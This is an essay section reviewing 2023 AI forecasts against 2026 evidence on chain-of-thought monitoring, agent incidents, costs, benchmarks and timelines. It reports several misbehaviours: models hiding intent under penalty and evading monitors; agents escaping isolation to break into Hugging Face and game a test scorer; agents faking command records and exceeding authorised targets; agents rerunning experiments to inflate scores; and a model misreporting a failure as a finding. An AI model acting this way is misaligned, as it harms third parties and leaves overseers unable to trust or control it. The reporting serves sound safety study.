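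### Reading the agents' reasoning

Agents like Codex do much of their planning in the model's chain of thought instead of in messages that a scaffold passes around. Cotton-Barratt's hope for transparency now depends largely on the chain of thought.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a second model that read agents' chains of thought could catch the agents subverting tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. When OpenAI penalised these "bad thoughts" in training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. Cotton-Barratt saw this danger in systems that mix readable plans with selected agency.

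A chain of thought can also mislead when no one has penalised the model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. A model may settle on its answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra tokens for computation that the words don't describe. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, which researchers can test for by rewording the text and checking whether the model does worse.

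Oversight doesn't always need an agent's written reasoning to be perfectly faithful. A monitor can stop an agent that mentions stealing a password even if the rest of its reasoning is a poor record of how it decided what to do. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa, so researchers have to show each separately.

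The most worrying recent evidence is about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how much its chain of thought reveals about misbehaviour, compared with earlier models. Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the essay's argument that complicated schemes would have to appear in the text.

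Astra is also better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and it got better at this during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, so avoiding penalties for bad thoughts may not be enough to keep the text informative. In one test, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it write less, and it then sometimes escaped detection. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it was told to evade monitoring.

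The other leading companies report milder problems, according to Davies and Bearman. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models but still legible. It also said the model was no better than an earlier Gemini at controlling its chain of thought, after accounting for length. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in more powerful models. The companies measure these problems differently, so nobody can rank them with much confidence.

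Outsiders often can't check a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives users of several of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning. For these models, only the company and those it invites have anything like the access Cotton-Barratt imagined for overseers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spend six days at the company studying what the agents had written. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

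OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they began to look for ways to cheat. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

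When the agents broke into another company's systems during a test, their reasoning indicated that most of them wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Judged by their actions alone, they would have seemed to be trying to steal the answers. Agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

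The record was not entirely reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, although the cases the investigators saw were small tests and easy to notice. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing for roughly a week of activity. Cotton-Barratt had been more optimistic about how well automated checking would work.

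A larger problem was that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring wasn't running. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said the monitoring would probably have caught the activity.

The incident partly matches the first risk on the essay's list, early misaligned agents that get loose and do damage. These agents acted against their developer's wishes, coordinated for days and attacked a real company. But the investigators did not describe them setting themselves up to survive independently, which is central to the essay's version of the risk, and the agents' main aim was to get a passing score on a test. One would expect training that rewards passing scores to produce that aim, but the investigation did not cover how the models came to behave this way. It also covered mainly 7 to 13 July, although other unauthorised activity happened before and after.

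OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra attacked outside targets in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to produce this behaviour, Astra's chain of thought always included reasoning about what was in scope, but Astra often went ahead anyway.

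## How have its predictions about work, research and timing turned out?

To predict the early uses of language models, Cotton-Barratt imagined that employers could hire a great many fairly expert people who cost a lot to train and then work very fast for a tiny fraction of the minimum wage, "but they're all a bit drunk and only working from home". He expected the models to be useful first for work that doesn't need great reliability or long chains of reasoning, and where the same model can do a lot without retraining. He also expected employers to find ways around the unreliability, such as automatic error checking, because the gains from doing so would be large.

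### What the experts cost

In mid-2023, OpenAI charged about ten cents for 750 words from GPT-4. Someone typing 75 words a minute would need ten minutes to write that much, so an hour's worth of typing came to about $0.60, or perhaps 5% of the minimum wage in a rich country. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the true cost was lower, since OpenAI sold its older models for about a fiftieth as much.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. By the same arithmetic, an hour's typing costs $0.24, down from $0.60 with GPT-4. That is a modest fall for three years, but Fable 5.2 is also far better than GPT-4, the best model of 2023. The price of a fixed standard of work has fallen much faster. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimated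 that it was falling 13-fold a year. Three years at that rate would bring GPT-4's $0.60 down to about $0.0003.

How fast prices fall depends heavily on the task. An older analysis by Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, while the rate for other milestones ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year for solving problems from one mathematics contest.

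Typing speed has also become a poor basis for pricing this work, because models now write out so much reasoning before they answer. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task across nine benchmarks. That is about $35 an hour, nearly 60 times the essay's figure and well above the minimum wage. The comparison is loose, since the model may do in 45 minutes what takes a person much longer. But price has started to matter again for the most capable models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify for many tasks.

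The comparison to drunkenness has held up better than the arithmetic. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a test in which each model tried every accounting task eight times. The best model solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once, but no model solved more than 2.6% on all eight tries. A sober accountant who can reconcile a set of books once can usually do it again. The models date from the middle of 2026, and newer ones may be more consistent.

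### Which work came first

Cotton-Barratt named expert advice, management and "perhaps" software as early uses. He thought advice and much of management needed no significant progress in foundation models, but he was unsure about designing complex software.

Software work changed first, and Cotton-Barratt had good reasons to be optimistic about it, since code is already a kind of language and it is easy to check whether a program works. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra. It used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks and called the model one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

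The time this saves is harder to estimate. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, these estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of contributors' working days. The figure was 2% a year earlier, but that was only two days out of 101, and it fell below 1% the next quarter.

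Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. For the typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates of the hours was two and a half times the lowest. These engineers also build a coding agent for a living, so other programmers may gain less.

Management is further behind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, ran agents in working business systems for departments such as human resources, IT support and customer service. It scored them on whether the company's databases ended up in the right state. In July the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 51%.

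Models did worse on longer projects. The same firm built another test from thousands of scattered emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts, and The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Cotton-Barratt had warned that management might be trickier than advice, because companies want reliable managers and each organisation is messy in its own way. The scores clearly reflect the first problem but hardly capture the second, since the benchmark doesn't include things like colleagues' resentment of a new system.

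None of these tests measures expert advice as people receive it. On Mercor's accounting tasks, which come closest, the best models met a little over half of the criteria for professional work. Cotton-Barratt argued that people who can't afford a professional may prefer slightly unreliable advice to none, and a professional standard is the wrong test of that claim.

Models' scores have risen much faster than their effects on the economy. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) offer an explanation in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave models real tasks from their own workplace, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but all of their work would have gone back for revision. Because a person still had to find and fix the mistakes, a model that scores 65% saves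 much less than 65% of the labour.

Epoch had already handed one simple task, making basic charts, to Fable 5.1 because it usually got them right the first time. Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

Freelance work shows a similar pattern, but from a lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on a paid freelance project is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, but Human Progress quotes the index's makers as saying that the rate is now "rapidly increasing".

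### Mathematics and research

Cotton-Barratt thought two other uses, research and what he called executive capacity, mattered more than these three. Executive capacity is the ability to look at the world, decide how it should be different, and make and carry out plans to change it. He expected both to be harder to automate because they involve keeping more in mind at once, and because the best work often starts from a vision that someone then struggles to put into words, which is not how a language model naturally operates. It is also hard to tell which line of thought is better without trying it in the world, which may be slow.

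That last difficulty mostly doesn't apply to mathematics, where progress in 2026 was very rapid. FrontierMath is among the hardest tests of mathematical reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on its top tier at the start of the year, and Fable 5 then reached 88%. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra and says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

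Cotton-Barratt thought progress would probably slow somewhat near human level, where another method would have to take over from imitation. In mathematics, reinforcement learning took over and progress did not slow. Models went from under 10% to 98% within a year and helped with problems no human had solved, passing through the human range with no visible break in the trend.

The length of the tasks that models can complete doesn't show a break either. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists METR's time horizons as about 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026. This is weaker evidence, because the measure is based on how long a task takes a skilled person, so a model could do day-long tasks without being better than a good professional at any of them. The measure is also becoming hard to extend, and METR said in June that it had no robust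 figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents have done less well at AI research itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The human method has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper on that method, each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

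On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its version made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and most of what Sol did resembled earlier work. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and both recognized in their reasoning that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

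Epoch also tested newer models that were probably trained on the paper, and they did better but didn't fully match its results. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but stopped after several bad results. So a lack of ideas was only part of the problem.

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues, working on a Princeton evaluation project called CRUX, tested agents on more open-ended research. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then had the papers' authors review the results. The agents did all the engineering unaided. R&D World reports that the two results scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections, and that one reviewer found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The sample was very small, and the reviewers knew how they had answered the same question, which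 may have made them harsher on other approaches.

Cotton-Barratt's own explanation, that models advance quickly where success is easy to measure and struggle where it isn't, is broadly right. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also distinguishes narrow tasks with verifiable results from research as people practise it. The Epoch test complicates this explanation, because those agents did have a score to aim at, though not a cheap and exact one. A computer that checks a proof gives the same result every time, but training a model costs money, and two runs of the same method can come out differently. An agent can therefore mistake luck for progress or pass it off as progress.

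A score can be enough to guide research agents on a well-specified problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents outperform human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Clune (2026) describes a system that carries out a whole research project and writes it up. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a conference workshop, though the workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

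The Epoch and CRUX tests of open-ended research provide little evidence yet about the predicted slowdown near human level. That slowdown begins only once agents reach the level of good human researchers, and the agents tested remained well short of it.

### Executive capacity

There is much less evidence on executive capacity. Mowshowitz mentions that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, gave Fable 5.2 several deliberately difficult requests, including one to start a profitable business, and afterwards called the model "jagged AGI". A serious trial would give many agents some money and a year, then compare their accounts with those of human founders. Cotton-Barratt's doubt that finetuning alone could soon produce a successful founder has not been refuted, mainly because no one has run such a trial.

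Some evidence suggests that agents can do parts of the job. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that an agent in the CRUX project built an app that reached Apple's App Store. The agent that directed others during the Hugging Face break-in showed executive capacity.

Judgement is weaker. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models being tested. An executive that makes this kind of mistake will plan badly, however well its subordinates carry out the plans.

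### Humans and AI together

Cotton-Barratt expected teams of humans and AI, which he called centaurs, to do research and executive work before AI could do it alone, and to outperform full automation for a while. He thought the length of this period mattered a lot, especially its later part, when research might be many times more efficient than in 2023. The longer it lasted, the more the world would have changed by the time full automation arrived.

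In AI research, the first half of this has come true. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026), agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. This fits the Epoch results, where the agents' write-ups were misleading enough that someone had to check everything.

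These studies mostly didn't test whether centaurs outperform full automation. Wen and colleagues compared agents with humans, and the Epoch and CRUX tests compared agents with work that humans had already done. A proper test would give the same problem to a human-AI team and to an unaided agent. The rejected papers suggest that the team would do better on open-ended questions. On a well-specified problem with a good metric, the human might add little and slow the work down.

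### The dates

In December 2023, Cotton-Barratt thought that people might deploy systems that "do a lot of stuff in the world", built on models within easy reach, over the next 5 to 10 years. That means roughly the end of 2028 to the end of 2033. He thought full automation of research and executive capacity was most likely 5 to 15 years away, or about 2028 to 2038, but said he was not confident. He also found it plausible that several years of transformative growth would come before anything wilder.

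All three predictions are still open. Only three years have passed, too few for any of them to have failed because progress was too slow. The second could still fail if full automation arrived before the end of 2028. In June, METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would make fully automated AI research possible, and FutureSearch notes that Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon lists its threshold for automating such research as not reached. FutureSearch gives Google about a 30% chance of reporting that it has crossed such a threshold by late 2027. Crossing it would be striking, but still some way short of automating all research and all executive work. The third prediction has no clear starting point because there is no agreed way to tell when transformative growth has begun.

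The order of events already looks different from the one in the essay. Cotton-Barratt imagined the early years as something like the Industrial Revolution or the Wild West, with startups applying AI to one trade after another and gradually reducing human oversight. A race for full automation would come later, after cheap advice and management had changed the world a good deal. But Normal Tech describes automating AI research as the leading laboratories' current goal, while Hong and colleagues are still explaining why the economic effects are so small.

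Cotton-Barratt's claim that language models would have big impacts "even without further breakthroughs" can no longer be tested, because businesses would have had to spend a decade fitting GPT-4 and similar models into their work, and they switched to better models as soon as those appeared. There is some indirect evidence against the stronger versions of the claim. In early 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave the best available agents some tasks from his own job, and Hong and colleagues report that the agents failed all of them. If models more than two years newer than GPT-4 couldn't do that work, better software around GPT-4 probably wouldn't have been enough. Cotton-Barratt did say that if he was wrong, the most likely reason was some missing ability, "perhaps something about reliability", though he guessed that it wouldn't be a big problem.

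### Ngo's dated forecast

Richard Ngo's forecast of May 2023 is easier to check. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* rates AI systems against human experts who have a set amount of time for a task. A "1-hour AGI" beats most experts who have an hour, on most cognitive tasks. Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs, and he listed what he considered more likely than not by the end of 2025.

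| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The best humans still pursue a plan over several days more robustly | Time horizon of about 6 hours in 2025 (Import AI) | Right |
| The best humans are still better at finding new theorems | Opus 4.5 under 10% on FrontierMath's top tier in early 2026 (The Decoder) | Probably right |
| AI beats anyone at any 10-minute office task on a computer | Agents failed all of Ho's tasks in early 2026 (Hong and colleagues) | Probably wrong, though Ho's tasks may take longer |
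| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps by itself | An agent's app had reached the App Store by July 2026 (MINT Research) | Unsettled, since the evidence comes after the deadline |

In the comments, Ngo guessed that the time over which models can work coherently would grow tenfold every 18 months, reaching several days in six or seven years. At that rate, it would have grown about 50-fold from May 2023 to the end of 2025. METR's time horizon grew about 90-fold over that period, from 4 minutes to 6 hours, although it requires only 50% reliability and covers a narrower range of tasks.

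Ngo gave a date, so a reader set up betting markets on his list, and anyone could start checking it in January 2026. Cotton-Barratt's earliest date is the end of 2028, and even then people looking at the same economy could disagree about whether AI was doing "a lot of stuff".
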